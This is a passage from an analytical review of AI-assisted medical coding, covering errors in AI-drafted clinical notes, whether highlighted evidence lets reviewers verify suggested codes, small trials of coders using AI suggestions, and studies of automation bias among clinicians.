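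### Errors in the note itself

A highlight shows only that the note contains the words. If the note is wrong, a reviewer can confirm the wording, the context and the coding rule and still record a disease that the patient never had.

Copied text is a familiar source of such errors. A doctor may start a progress note from yesterday's and forget to delete a line. If "probable pneumonia" stays in the notes for five days after a scan has ruled it out, a system can highlight it five times. All five passages come from one early guess, although the repetition looks like strong support. If the line reaches the discharge summary, it also meets the inpatient rule for uncertain diagnoses. The reviewer would need to see when someone first wrote the line and what the doctors learned afterwards.

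Software that drafts notes adds another step at which errors can enter. Typically, such a system transcribes the conversation between doctor and patient, a language model turns the transcript into a note, and the doctor edits and signs it. A second system can then suggest codes from the finished note. Small changes in the draft can have large effects on the codes:

- The patient says that her mother had diabetes, and the draft lists diabetes among the patient's own conditions.
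- The doctor says "it could be pneumonia", and the draft gives the diagnosis as pneumonia.
- The doctor mentions a drug, and the draft adds the disease that it usually treats.

In an outpatient clinic, the second change turns a diagnosis that coders must not record into one they should. The coding model may then work correctly and highlight the right word. Its highlight might be more convincing than one from a note written by a person, because a language model tends to write complete, tidy sentences.

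The doctor's signature is the main safeguard, because the coding rules rely on the doctor's statement, and by signing the draft the doctor adopts it as that statement. But a busy doctor may sign without reading closely, as many Norwegian doctors admitted doing with coding queries. A professional coder is less able to check the draft because they never heard the conversation. Linking each sentence of the note to the matching part of the transcript would help, if the clinic keeps the transcript and someone has time to check it.

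The danger is greater if the same software suggests a code and drafts the sentence that would justify it. Once the doctor signs the note, that sentence can be highlighted as evidence for the code, although it exists only because the software suggested the code.

Common tests of coding models cannot detect errors in the note itself. One collection that Shing and colleagues used has 423 outpatient notes that summarize conversations, and the human coders saw only the notes. If a note misreported what the patient said, the reference standard would contain the same mistake, and a model that repeated it would be scored as correct.

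### Whether an explanation must let people verify the answer

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations like these improve a decision only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer. Showing how the AI reached the answer is not enough. They measure success by "complementary performance", which means that a person and an AI together make decisions more accurately or with fewer resources than either would alone.

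Their main example is a maze. An AI predicts that there is a way through, and a person has to decide whether to believe it. Without an explanation, the person can only trust the prediction or solve the maze themselves. If the AI also draws the path, the person can trace it in a few seconds, accept the answer if the path is open, and solve the maze only if it is blocked.

Even a poor AI is useful if a person can always tell whether its answer is correct. In another of their examples, the AI is right 10% of the time and a person working alone is right 80% of the time. The person accepts the AI's correct answers and solves the other cases unaided, so the pair is right in 82% of cases (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80).

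The benefit shrinks quickly if people make mistakes when they check. Let $a$ be the share of the AI's answers that are right, $h$ the person's accuracy alone, and $e$ the share of wrong answers that the person accepts. If the person recognizes every correct answer, the accuracy of the pair is

$$a + (1-a)(1-e)\,h$$

In the example, if the person accepts one in ten of the AI's wrong answers, the result falls from 82% to 74.8%, which is worse than the person alone. A more accurate AI lets the pair tolerate more checking mistakes. If the AI and the person are each right 80% of the time, the pair reaches 96% with perfect checking and 92% if the person accepts a quarter of the wrong answers. These figures are optimistic for coding because they assume that the person does as well on the notes the AI got wrong as on the others, whereas both are likely to get difficult notes wrong.

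Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 tasks from earlier studies. They judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in five of these tasks, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24 tasks. In those three, people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence also did better than either alone, so the explanations may have added nothing.

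Highlighted text may or may not be enough to answer a question. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source that names Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace is enough to establish where he was born. However, if a film review is highlighted where it praises the special effects, the review may still be negative, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. Text highlighted for a medical code can be like either example. Even a direct statement is enough only if its source is trustworthy, and a clinical note with copied or badly drafted text may not be.

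#### Objections

The argument can look circular. If an explanation "allows verification" when people can use it to tell right answers from wrong ones, then naturally such explanations improve decisions. Fok and Weld acknowledge that their theory may seem self-evident. Their substantive claim is that most tested explanations do not allow verification, and the evidence for this is weaker than it appears in the table. They classified the tasks themselves when the results were already public, and only five tasks met the criterion. Having raters who had not seen the results classify the tasks would be a fairer test.

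An explanation can also help by exposing a bad reason, even if it cannot confirm a good one. If a system diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has reason to doubt the diagnosis. Fok and Weld accept this but think it seldom helps much, because wrong answers often come with credible reasons, and an answer with a bad reason may still be right, so the person has to solve the problem from scratch. Exposing bad reasons may help somewhat more in coding than they expect, since a reviewer who sees "metformin" as the only evidence for diabetes knows what to ask the doctor.

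Fok and Weld's argument concerns one decision at a time, whereas professional coders review suggestions from the same system every day. A coder who repeatedly sees a relative's illness highlighted as evidence for a patient's code will learn to check for that error, even if no single highlight verified anything. Fok and Weld agree that faithful explanations may help people learn what an AI can do. This could substantially benefit a hospital that uses one tool for years.

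Saving time is also a reasonable argument for highlights if the reviewer only has to check the suggested codes. The argument is weaker if the reviewer is responsible for the complete list, because finding a missing code still requires reading the note. Gan and colleagues similarly point out that in fully automated coding, a single error in a case means a person has to go back to the whole note.

#### Codes that are easy and hard to verify

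For some codes, the highlighted text is nearly enough to verify the code. Beckh and colleagues compared the evidence that coders had marked in MDACE with the official code descriptions. The two were nearly the same for snoring and for fluid around the heart. A reviewer who sees the word "snoring" only has to check that the patient is the one who snores. For most codes, however, the marked words had almost nothing in common with the description, so the reviewer has to supply the medical knowledge that connects them.

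Evidence for high blood pressure is also easy to recognize. Coders marked it 133 times, in only eight different wordings, such as "HTN". But chronic kidney disease elsewhere in the record can change the code, so the highlighted text is enough to verify the condition but not quite enough to verify the code.

A history of smoking is a harder case. The 20 marked passages had 19 different wordings. In one, the coder marked only "in the distant past", in a sentence about how much the patient used to smoke. A system that marked the same four words would get a perfect overlap score, but a reviewer couldn't tell from those words alone that the code was about tobacco.

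Choosing the main diagnosis is harder still, as another version of the maze shows. Suppose the maze has three exits and the person must decide which is closest. Fok and Weld expect that showing a path to the AI's preferred exit would not help, because the person would still have to find the other two routes. They expect that showing the shortest path to each exit would help, but they did not test either prediction. In coding, this would mean showing the evidence for every condition that might have caused the admission. The reviewer would also have to know the rule for choosing between those conditions, and many of the Norwegian doctors the auditors surveyed did not know it.

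The completeness of a list of codes is the hardest thing to verify. Highlights can show that a code has support, but they can't show whether the rest of the record contains anything else to code.

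## Trials of coders and clinicians working with AI suggestions

Suggestions and highlights may make reviewers faster or more accurate, but only experiments with people can show this. The published experiments are few and small. They provide some evidence that suggestions save time, at least on longer notes, and weaker evidence that suggestions improve accuracy. There is almost no evidence about highlights, because whenever researchers added them, they also changed something else.

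### Long and short notes in Norway and Sweden

Chomutare and colleagues recruited nurses, coding experts and physicians for their trial of Easy-ICD between November 2023 and May 2024. They invited more than 100 people, enrolled 17 and analyzed complete data from 15, of whom 11 had over five years' experience. The researchers suspect that the volunteers liked new technology more than most coders do. They had also heard coders worry that AI would take their jobs, which may have kept some people away.

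Every participant coded the same 20 Swedish discharge summaries online, first ten long ones averaging 307 words and then ten short ones averaging 166. Nine people used the tool only for the short summaries and six only for the long ones, giving 300 coded summaries in total. All the summaries came from a gastrointestinal department, and the tool was trained on only 415 codes for digestive diseases, so the task was much narrower than ordinary hospital coding.

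| Outcome | Without the tool | With the tool | Difference with the tool (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time, long notes | 270 s | 121.5 s | 123 s faster (81 to 164 s faster) |
| Median time, short notes | 101.5 s | 119 s | 11 s slower (34 s slower to 8 s faster) |
| Accuracy, long notes | 56 of 90 (62%) | 40 of 60 (67%) | 4.4 points higher (11.4 lower to 19.5 higher) |
| Accuracy, short notes | 36 of 60 (60%) | 63 of 90 (70%) | 10 points higher (5.4 lower to 25.5 higher) |

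The 123 seconds is presumably the median of all pairwise differences in coding time between notes coded without the tool and notes coded with it, which need not equal the gap between the two medians. The time difference is the only statistically significant result. The trial neither shows that the tool improves accuracy nor rules out a large improvement.

Accuracy here means agreement with the single senior coder's reference standard. The researchers count each note as either right or wrong and do not explain how they scored a participant who found only some of a note's codes.

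#### Repeated notes and unequal groups

The confidence intervals are too narrow because the researchers treated the coded notes as independent. In each half of the trial, every participant coded ten notes, and a slow coder is likely to be slow on all ten. If each person codes $m$ notes and the correlation between two notes by the same person is $\rho$, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

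$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

With a correlation of 0.3, for example, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 90 long notes coded without the tool would then contain about as much information as 24 independent ones. The interval for the time saving would be nearly twice as wide, from roughly 43 to 203 seconds, but would still exclude zero. This flaw alone therefore does not account for the result.

A bigger problem is that six of the nine people who coded the long notes unaided were Norwegian, compared with one of the six who had the tool. Norwegian coders can usually read Swedish, but probably more slowly than Swedes do. The median times by group show how much this could matter.

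| Group | Long notes | Short notes |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (nine people, six of them Norwegian) | 270 s without the tool | 119 s with the tool |
| Group 2 (six people, one of them Norwegian) | 121.5 s with the tool | 101.5 s without the tool |

Chomutare and colleagues conclude that the tool is more useful for long notes. But Group 2 may simply have been faster. Suppose the tool multiplies everyone's coding time by $r$, whatever the length of the note, and Group 2 takes $k$ times as long as Group 1 under the same conditions. The medians then give

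$$rk = \frac{121.5}{270} = 0.45, \qquad \frac{r}{k} = \frac{119}{101.5} \approx 1.17$$

and so $r \approx 0.73$ and $k \approx 0.62$. In that case, the tool saves 27% of the time on long and short notes alike, and Group 2 is 38% faster than Group 1 with or without it. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations. The tool probably did save time on long notes, but the published reduction of 46% may be far too high.

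A crossover trial normally avoids this problem by comparing each person with themselves. The researchers lost that advantage by putting all the long notes first and analyzing the two halves separately, which they acknowledge reduced statistical efficiency. The allocation was also less random than the trial's name suggests, because the software alternated between the groups. But with so few people, a proper random draw could easily have produced the same imbalance.

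#### The sample-size calculation

To plan the trial, the researchers assumed a medium effect of $d = 0.5$ standard deviations, a significance level of 5% and a power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Their formula for the number of observations per group, as printed, gives

$$n = \frac{z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta}{d^2} = \frac{1.96+0.84}{0.25} \approx 11$$

However, the article gives a target of about 32. Squaring the numerator produces this number (7.84/0.25 ≈ 31.4), so the missing square is probably a printing error. The more serious mistake is that even the corrected formula applies to a single group or to paired differences. Comparing two separate groups requires twice as many observations in each:

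$$n = \frac{2(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2}{d^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.84}{0.25} \approx 63$$

Each comparison had 60 notes coded by six people on one side and 90 notes coded by nine people on the other. That would almost be enough notes if they were independent, but notes coded by the same person are not.

The original plan was better. The trial's protocol, *Improving Quality of ICD-10 (International Statistical Classification of Diseases, Tenth Revision) Coding* (Chomutare, Lamproudis and colleagues, 2024), set a target of up to 30 participants and included tests comparing each person's results with and without the tool. Two coders were to set the reference standard independently and then reconcile their differences, and the researchers planned to report F1 as well as accuracy. The final article has none of these features. Recruitment was slow and stopped when funding ran out.

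### Thirteen weeks at a Taiwanese hospital

The trial by Dai and colleagues was much larger and took place during ordinary work. Eleven certified coding specialists at the Kaohsiung hospital enrolled, but one who was close to retirement refused to use the AI interface and withdrew. From October to December 2024, the other ten rotated weekly between coding manually and coding with suggestions from one of three models. The models were BioMistral; PubMedGPT-2, an older generative model; and HAN, a classifier that also highlights key terms for its codes. The coders knew whether they had AI suggestions but not which model had produced them.

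Across 10,688 records, the coders were significantly faster with each of the three models than without AI.

| Model | F1 on the trial's records | Time saved | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral | Up to 77.9% | Second most | Highest |
| PubMedGPT-2 | 52.8% | Most | Second highest |
| HAN, with highlights | 22.2% | Least | Lowest |

HAN's time saving is hard to explain. With a precision of 33.5% and a recall of 16.6%, it would suggest about two of a note's twelve correct codes, along with four wrong ones. A coder who has to reject four suggestions and find the other ten codes unaided should hardly be faster than one who works without suggestions.

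The coders may have seen better suggestions than this score implies. Lu, Liou and colleagues (2025) studied the same hospital in *Application of Clinical Department–Specific AI-Assisted Coding Using Taiwan Diagnosis-Related Groups* and report an F1 of 66% for their HAN model. But the timing of the trial could also have produced a saving that had little to do with the suggestions.

The coders used AI for 37% of records in October, 80% in November and 91% in December, so most of the manual coding was probably done early in the trial. Suppose the hospital had the same number of records each month, and coders averaged 20 minutes per record in October, 18 in November and 16 in December, with or without AI. The records coded with AI would then average 17.5 minutes and the others 19.2, even though AI had no effect. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adjust for the week, and advise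 against treating the time savings as strictly causal.

These percentages also raise doubts about the randomization. Three of the four ways of working used AI, so an even rotation would have kept AI's share near 75%. Either the schedule was far from even, or coders did not always use AI when scheduled to. The researchers attribute the increase to growing familiarity and trust, which suggests that coders had some choice. If so, they may have used AI mainly for the easier records.

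Like the Scandinavian researchers, Dai and colleagues treated each coding session as independent, even though all the records came from ten people. Their P values therefore make the evidence look stronger than it is.

#### What "maintaining accuracy" means

The article's summary states that AI assistance reduced coding time "while maintaining accuracy". However, the trial's stated outcomes were time and satisfaction, and the main article does not compare the accuracy of codes recorded with and without AI. The only accuracy figures it gives are for the models.

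These figures cannot supply the missing evidence, because the codes used to score the models probably came from the same coders, who often had suggestions on screen. Model and coder could therefore agree closely whether the coders reviewed the suggestions carefully or not at all. To check the claim about accuracy, independent coders would have to recode a sample of records without knowing which had involved AI.

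Lu and colleagues compared HAN's suggestions with the codes that professional coders recorded after checking those suggestions, in 2,632 discharges from early 2023. HAN's full list matched the coder's in only 17% of cases and omitted the main diagnosis in about a third. The study reports an error rate of 1.9% for coders at this hospital, but its method misses an important type of error.

However, a coder reread the record only when the model and the first coder disagreed on the main diagnosis. The 1.9% may well include cases where the model was right and the coder wrong. But this check could not find commission errors in the main diagnosis, because if the first coder had accepted a wrong one from the model, nobody would have reread the record.

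Lu and colleagues also conclude that AI assistance reduces coders' working time, although they did not measure it. They cite a recent crossover study as proof that AI assistance reduces workload, but the reference is to the Easy-ICD trial's protocol, which contains no results.

The two articles about Kaohsiung also differ on when AI suggestions began. Lu and colleagues give February 2023. Dai and colleagues report that coders were then using the new interface only to enter codes manually, and that AI suggestions were introduced in October 2024. If the earlier date is right, the coders in the trial had already worked with suggestions for more than a year, and their manual coding may not be representative of coders who have never used them.

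#### Satisfaction and the model with highlights

During the trial, coders rated their satisfaction when the software prompted them at random moments, giving 1,947 valid answers. They gave the least favorable ratings to HAN, the only model that Dai and colleagues describe as highlighting key terms. The highlights may not be the reason, because HAN was also by far the least accurate model. Coders may have disliked its codes but found the highlights useful, or they may have ignored the highlights. Showing HAN's suggestions with highlights in some weeks and without them in others would have shown how the highlights affected satisfaction.

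Satisfaction is a poor measure of accuracy. A coder might like a tool because it reduces reading, even if reading less leads to more mistakes.

Coders with less than ten years' experience were less satisfied than the most senior coders, although Dai and colleagues had expected the opposite. The researchers propose that experienced coders can use suggestions to check their own judgment, while junior coders may be unsure how to validate them. This is plausible, but with only ten people, one or two strong opinions could produce this pattern. The researchers describe these comparisons as exploratory.

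### Experiments that found better accuracy

The evidence for better accuracy comes mainly from two smaller experiments. The older one, *Automatic ICD-10 Coding and Training System* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021), tested a neural network with coders at another Taiwanese hospital, using 60 discharge notes from February 2021. The most experienced of nine coders set the reference standard, and the other eight worked in four groups of two. Each group first coded ten notes unaided and then five different notes with the model's predicted codes.

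The coders' median F1 rose from 0.832 to 0.922, while their median time barely changed, from 5 minutes 39 seconds to 5 minutes 43 seconds. F1 rose for six of the eight coders and fell for two. The researchers report the improvement as significant at the 5% level, but the result is borderline. An exact version of their test, applied to the eight coders' published averages, gives a P value of about 0.055. The usual approximation, which is less reliable with eight people, gives just under 0.05.

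A more basic weakness is that everyone coded unaided first, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or from easier notes in the second part. The coder with the lowest unaided F1 improved the most, from 0.652 to 0.892, while the coder with the highest fell from 0.980 to 0.951. Suggestions may help weaker coders more, but a very low or very high score on ten notes is also partly luck, and the next score would tend to be closer to average even without suggestions.

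Highlights probably did not affect this result. The system could highlight key words using attention weights, but only under a separate tab for training new coders. Chen and colleagues report giving participants only record numbers and predicted codes in the assisted part of the experiment.

They also claim in their conclusion that the system shortened coding from 20–40 minutes to 30 seconds per case. The 30 seconds covers only the computer's prediction of the codes, without human review. Coders who reviewed the predictions took nearly six minutes per case, no less than when they coded without the system. Five of the eight coders were still willing to use it in their work.

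The newer experiment came closer to testing evidence. *MKE-Coder* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for Chinese hospital records, where the written diagnoses average fewer than four words. The system looks elsewhere in the record for evidence on four aspects of a candidate code: the cause of the disease, its site in the body, its pathology and its clinical signs. For pneumonia due to *Pseudomonas*, for instance, it would look for evidence of both the bacterium and the lung disease. It recommends a code only if the evidence supports all the relevant aspects.

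Coders in a simulated setting worked on 100 records alone, with codes from an older model called MSMN, or with the new system and its evidence.

| Coders | Accuracy gain over working alone | Accuracy gain over working with MSMN |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 8.65% | 6.66% |
| Intermediate | 3.35% | 3.30% |

The older model's codes seem to have helped the novices only a little, and the intermediate coders hardly at all. The evidence may not explain the rest of the gain, because the new system also suggested different codes from MSMN, and more accurate codes could have produced the same improvement with no evidence on screen. You and colleagues could have separated the two effects by adding a condition in which coders saw the new system's codes without the evidence.

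### Whether reviewers accepted wrong suggestions

A small improvement in average accuracy can hide errors that the tool causes. Suppose coders get 62 of 100 notes right on their own and 67 with a tool. The tool may have helped them with five notes and harmed none. Or it may have helped with 15 and misled them on ten that they would otherwise have coded correctly. A hospital would want to know which happened, because better training or a better interface might prevent those ten errors.

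The Easy-ICD trial came closest to answering this question. In its protocol, Chomutare and colleagues planned to examine how often coders adopted wrong suggestions and how these affected their performance. The software logged what participants did with each suggestion, but the 2025 article does not report how often they accepted wrong ones.

Participants using the tool gave a wrong answer for 47 of 150 notes. Some may have accepted a wrong suggestion when the right code was also on the list. In other cases, the list may not have contained the right code, or the participant may have rejected it and chosen something else. These failures call for different remedies. The researchers published their raw data with the article, so if the data include the logged suggestions, someone could still count how often each failure occurred.

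The trial could not have tested the effect of highlights separately from the effect of the suggested codes. According to the protocol, the interface used a color-coded visualization to explain its suggestions, but it was compared with an interface that had no AI suggestions.

Neither Dai and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report how often coders accepted wrong suggestions. The Kaohsiung hospital may well have the records needed to calculate this, since its software handled both the suggestions and the final codes, but a reference standard set by people who had not seen the suggestions is missing.

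Without such measurements, researchers predicting the benefits of human review have to assume how well reviewers perform. In *Revenue-sensitive evaluation of AI-assisted ICD-10-CM coding and human-AI collaboration*, Chen, Hsu and Chen (2026) simulated reviewers who checked the 20% of admissions with the highest estimated financial risk. PLM-ICD's F1 rose from 59.3% to 74.2% when the reviewers corrected every error in those admissions, and to 69.8% when they missed 30% of the errors.

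No people took part in this simulation. It assumed that reviewers miss 10% to 30% of errors, a range the researchers appear to have based on published error rates for coding. People reviewing a list of plausible suggestions could miss more. The simulation also leaves out cases where reviewers replace a correct code with a wrong one, and the researchers expect that these mistakes would reduce the benefit further.

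None of these experiments tested doctors coding their own notes. The physicians in the Scandinavian trial coded anonymous summaries of patients they had never met, and the article does not give their results separately. Yet junior doctors do much of the coding in Scandinavia, and physicians code many outpatient cases in Taiwan. They could be better reviewers than professional coders because they know the patient, but a lack of time and training could also make them worse.

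## Automation bias when reviewing suggested codes

No published coding trial reports how often reviewers accepted wrong suggestions, so the evidence must come from similar tasks, such as labelling phrases in notes, reading scans and editing drafted text. The concern in all of them is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice, or to do nothing when the system gives none, instead of checking for oneself. A reviewer who accepts a wrong suggestion makes a commission error, and one who fails to add a correct code that the system did not suggest makes an omission error.

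The standard systematic review is still *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), which examined 74 studies from several fields, with a focus on healthcare. Most research showed better overall performance with decision support, but people who evaluate such systems often overlook the new errors the systems introduce.

### Bias or reasonable trust

Accepting a suggestion quickly isn't always bias. If a tool is almost never wrong when it reads "HTN" as high blood pressure, a reviewer can sensibly glance at that suggestion and spend more time on a doubtful main diagnosis. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, call reliance appropriate when people follow automation that is right and don't follow it when it is wrong. Reviewers can't meet this standard exactly because they don't know in advance which suggestions are wrong, but they can check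 more carefully where the tool often errs or where an error does more harm. A reviewer who gives a cancer code taken from the history section the same quick glance as "HTN" is no longer adjusting their checks to the risk.

A wrong code on the final list doesn't prove automation bias, since the reviewer might have made the same mistake unaided. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, addresses this by counting the cases where people first judged correctly and then changed their answer to follow wrong advice. The drawback is that people must commit to an answer before they see the advice. Ordinary coding tools don't require this, and it may make people less willing to change their minds than usual.

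Researchers can test for automation bias by comparing coders' errors with and without the tool. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found that few studies had reported whether the bias was statistically significant against such a control. The comparison matters most for omission errors, because coders miss many conditions even without the tool. A missing code is evidence of bias only if coders would have found it more often on their own.

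### How a reviewer comes to accept or miss a code

Suppose a system suggests J18.9, unspecified pneumonia, and highlights "pneumonia" in the discharge diagnosis. The reviewer reads that line and accepts the code, but misses a later note that names *Pseudomonas* as the cause and an unhighlighted sentence about a low sodium level that the doctor treated. The highlight was accurate, but the reviewer made a commission error by accepting a code that wasn't specific enough and an omission error by failing to code the low sodium.

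Opening the right document may not stop a coder from accepting a wrong code. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a 2017 study in which medical students used a simulated prescribing system, cites experiments in which people followed wrong advice after viewing the information that contradicted it. A log showing that a coder opened the full record is therefore weak evidence that the coder checked the suggested code against it.

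A plausible answer can also lead clinicians to stop searching too early. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) describes clinicians who accept a system's guidance and stop looking for evidence to confirm it, an effect that is reportedly strongest when the system labels a case normal. In coding, the closest equivalent is a condition with no suggestion or highlight, which can look as if it needs no code. In an experiment with clinicians reported in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), withholding some of the AI's predictions reduced the harm from wrong advice overall but led to more false negatives, possibly because some clinicians took the missing prediction as reassurance.

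Accepting a suggestion usually takes one click, while replacing it can mean rereading the record, searching for a better code and perhaps writing to the doctor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Earlier reviews also list time pressure among the causes of automation bias, but *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the evidence for this as ambiguous, and the effect of time pressure may depend on the task.

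People also check less when a system has been right before. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results:

| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
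|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures probably overstate the bias somewhat, because the study had no group without suggestions, and some readers would have misjudged those 12 mammograms anyway. But a fall this large is hard to explain by difficult images alone.

More accurate systems tend to produce more automation bias, but not necessarily more errors. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 suggestions, of which 200 are wrong, and wary reviewers accept 20% of the wrong ones. The record then has 40 wrong codes. With a better tool that makes only 20 wrong suggestions, reviewers might relax and accept 60% of them, which leaves 12 wrong codes. The danger comes if the better tool gets worse without anyone noticing, for example after a change in the code set. If it starts to make 200 wrong suggestions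 and reviewers still accept 60% of them, they will record 120 wrong codes.

### Clinicians who linked phrases to concepts

Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) ran the experiment closest to code review, reported in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*. They recruited 18 clinicians from nine American medical institutions. Four had graduated from medical school and the rest were in their third or fourth year. Each clinician had to mark every phrase in a note that named a clinical concept and link it to one of more than 400,000 labels in a vocabulary. For example, "carbo" in a note about breast cancer had to be linked to the drug carboplatin. Each person worked for about eight hours in two stages.

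In the first stage, the clinicians chose the phrases themselves. Five of them then had to search for every label. Six saw a list of ten recommended labels, which included a correct one 83% of the time, and could still search. The other seven saw the same lists, except that the researchers had removed the correct label from a quarter of the examples where the phrase didn't exactly match a term in the vocabulary. This lowered the share of lists with a correct label to 73%.

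| Examples | Searched further, full lists | Searched further, weakened lists |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label on both lists | 17% | 17% |
| Correct label on neither list | 85% | 82% |
| Correct label removed from the weakened list | 15% | 73% |

The clinicians rarely searched for a label when the suggested list contained the right one, and usually searched when it didn't. But when the researchers had removed a label that the system would normally find, the clinicians searched only 73% of the time, significantly less often than on examples that the system could not handle at all. Some decided that the vocabulary had no label for the phrase. Others settled for a related label, such as "ultrasonography" for "echo", when a search would have found "echocardiogram".

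On these examples, the group with weakened lists correctly marked and labelled 53% of the concepts, compared with 76% in each of the other groups. The missing searches could explain nearly all of the difference. The clinicians without recommendations, who always had to search, got 76% right. If the clinicians with weakened lists had been equally successful whenever they searched, they would have got 0.73 × 0.76, or about 55%, right.

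A coding tool could easily cause the same problem. After the annual code revision, an outdated model may suggest a familiar code for a condition that now has a more specific one. The reviewer has seen the tool code this condition correctly many times and has little reason to look for a newer code.

Recommendations did have clear benefits. They cut the median time to choose a label from six seconds to three, and the clinicians with full lists made 12% more annotations than those without. Their median overall recall was also higher (80% against 76%), though not statistically significantly so.

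### Annotations filled in before the clinician starts

The second stage was closer to reviewing highlighted codes. Some clinicians opened notes in which the software had already boxed phrases and labelled each one. They could accept an annotation with one click, change its label or delete it. The boxes covered 76% of the 449 phrases in the reference standard. Every box was in the right place, and 85% had the correct label.

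One group also saw flags showing whether the system had high or low confidence in each label. Another saw extra boxes, taken from real errors by existing software, around text that nobody should annotate. A control group saw no boxes but still got the list of ten labels after choosing a phrase. The groups were very small, with three people in the control group and four or five in each of the others. The published group sizes add up to 17, although the paper describes the same 18 participants. It also gives the number of extra boxes as 21 in one place and 32 in another.

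| Outcome | Without boxes | With boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly annotated, where the box and label were right | 86% | Over 99% |
| Accepted unchanged, where only the label was wrong | No labels to accept | 17% |
| Kept, where the box itself was wrong | No boxes to keep | 33% |
| Phrases marked, where the system had no suggestion | 74% | 58% |
| Compound terms marked, where the system had no suggestion | 64% | 31% |

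All of these are medians except the 33%, which is an average, and the "over 99%", which covers all users with boxes.

The clinicians corrected most of the wrong labels, but one accepted only 8% of them and another accepted 58%. Accuracy in the first stage didn't predict who would accept more wrong labels. The person who accepted 58% had been more accurate than most of their group, and the one who accepted 8% had been less accurate.

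Users often made mistakes because they judged a concept by its name. For a patient with a persistent cough, ten users accepted "persistence", which the vocabulary defines as mental perseverance. Six accepted "balloon dilatation", a procedure, for a patient whose heart problem was "apical ballooning". The screen showed each concept's category, and one more click would have shown its definition. The confidence flags made no noticeable difference, and users said they gave them little attention.

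The drop in new annotations is the more worrying result. Everyone in the control group marked "RV thrombus", a blood clot in the right side of the heart, but only 46% of the people with boxes did. Levy and colleagues also compared the clinicians' results with their own from the first stage. The control group found 4% more of the phrases the system would not have suggested, while people with boxes found 12% fewer. Only one person found more with boxes than before.

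The participants did not notice this. All of them reported that the boxes made it easier to find the remaining phrases. One person, who had marked 63% of these phrases in the first stage and 37% in the second, wrote that they had double-checked for unmarked parts. If a hospital asks its coders whether they still read the whole note, they may sincerely give a wrong answer.

Even so, the people with boxes had slightly higher recall overall, because they gained more concepts than they lost. Of every 100 concepts, about 65 had a correct box and label, and the boxes raised the share of these annotated correctly from 86% to 99%, a gain of about eight concepts. Another 24 had no box, and the share of these annotated correctly fell from 74% to 58%, a loss of about four. Whether the gain justifies the loss depends on which concepts were lost. The system suggested only phrases that exactly matched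 a vocabulary term, so the boxes helped people with easy phrases and made them miss more of the harder ones.

The suggestions saved less time than users believed. Clinicians took a median of five seconds to settle on a label when the suggestion was correct, compared with seven seconds without a suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, they took about five seconds longer than people starting from scratch. If 85 of every 100 suggestions are correct, the correct ones save 170 seconds and the wrong ones add 75, for a net saving of about one second per suggestion. Some of the fastest users dealt with all the suggestions first and then scanned the rest of the text, and very fast users tended to make more mistakes.

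The control group also had recommended labels, so this stage nearly isolates the effect of marks in the text, but each box came with a label already selected. Levy and colleagues propose testing boxes without labels, which would show whether the marks alone draw attention away from the rest of the note.

### How reviewing billing codes differs

Levy's participants were labelling phrases for research, not coding hospital stays. They marked every mention of a concept and did not have to decide whether the condition was current, whether it had affected the stay or which diagnosis to list first. Most were students, and mistakes had no consequences. Professional coders know their rules better and may be more careful when somebody can audit their work.

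In other respects, coding is probably more prone to automation bias. A reviewer can tell from a single sentence that "persistence" is the wrong label for a cough, but may have to read the whole record to tell that the main diagnosis is wrong. Lyell and Coiera found automation bias mainly in tasks where the system's answer was hard to verify. Reviewers will therefore probably catch a wrong code for snoring much more often than a wrong main diagnosis.

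Omissions are also harder to see in a record with many documents. In Levy's notes, people missed unmarked phrases that were right among the boxes. Users also knew that ten labels were only a small selection from 400,000. A coder who receives a list of eleven codes for a hospital stay could more easily mistake it for the full list.

### Clinicians checking AI-drafted documents

Studies of AI-drafted text give some idea of how many errors clinicians catch in ordinary paperwork. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained factual errors or potentially harmful omissions. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to correct the errors adequately. They sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75% of the physicians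 considered the drafts safe.

This detection rate is poor, but the study had no group that wrote replies from scratch. Doctors might have left out some of the same warnings without a draft, in which case the draft didn't cause those omissions.

Another experiment did include unaided writing. Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, asked six emergency physicians in Seoul to write discharge notes for 50 cases and then, after an hour's break, to edit AI drafts for the same cases. The median time fell from 69.5 to 32 seconds. One draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the physicians removed them, but the least experienced one left them in.

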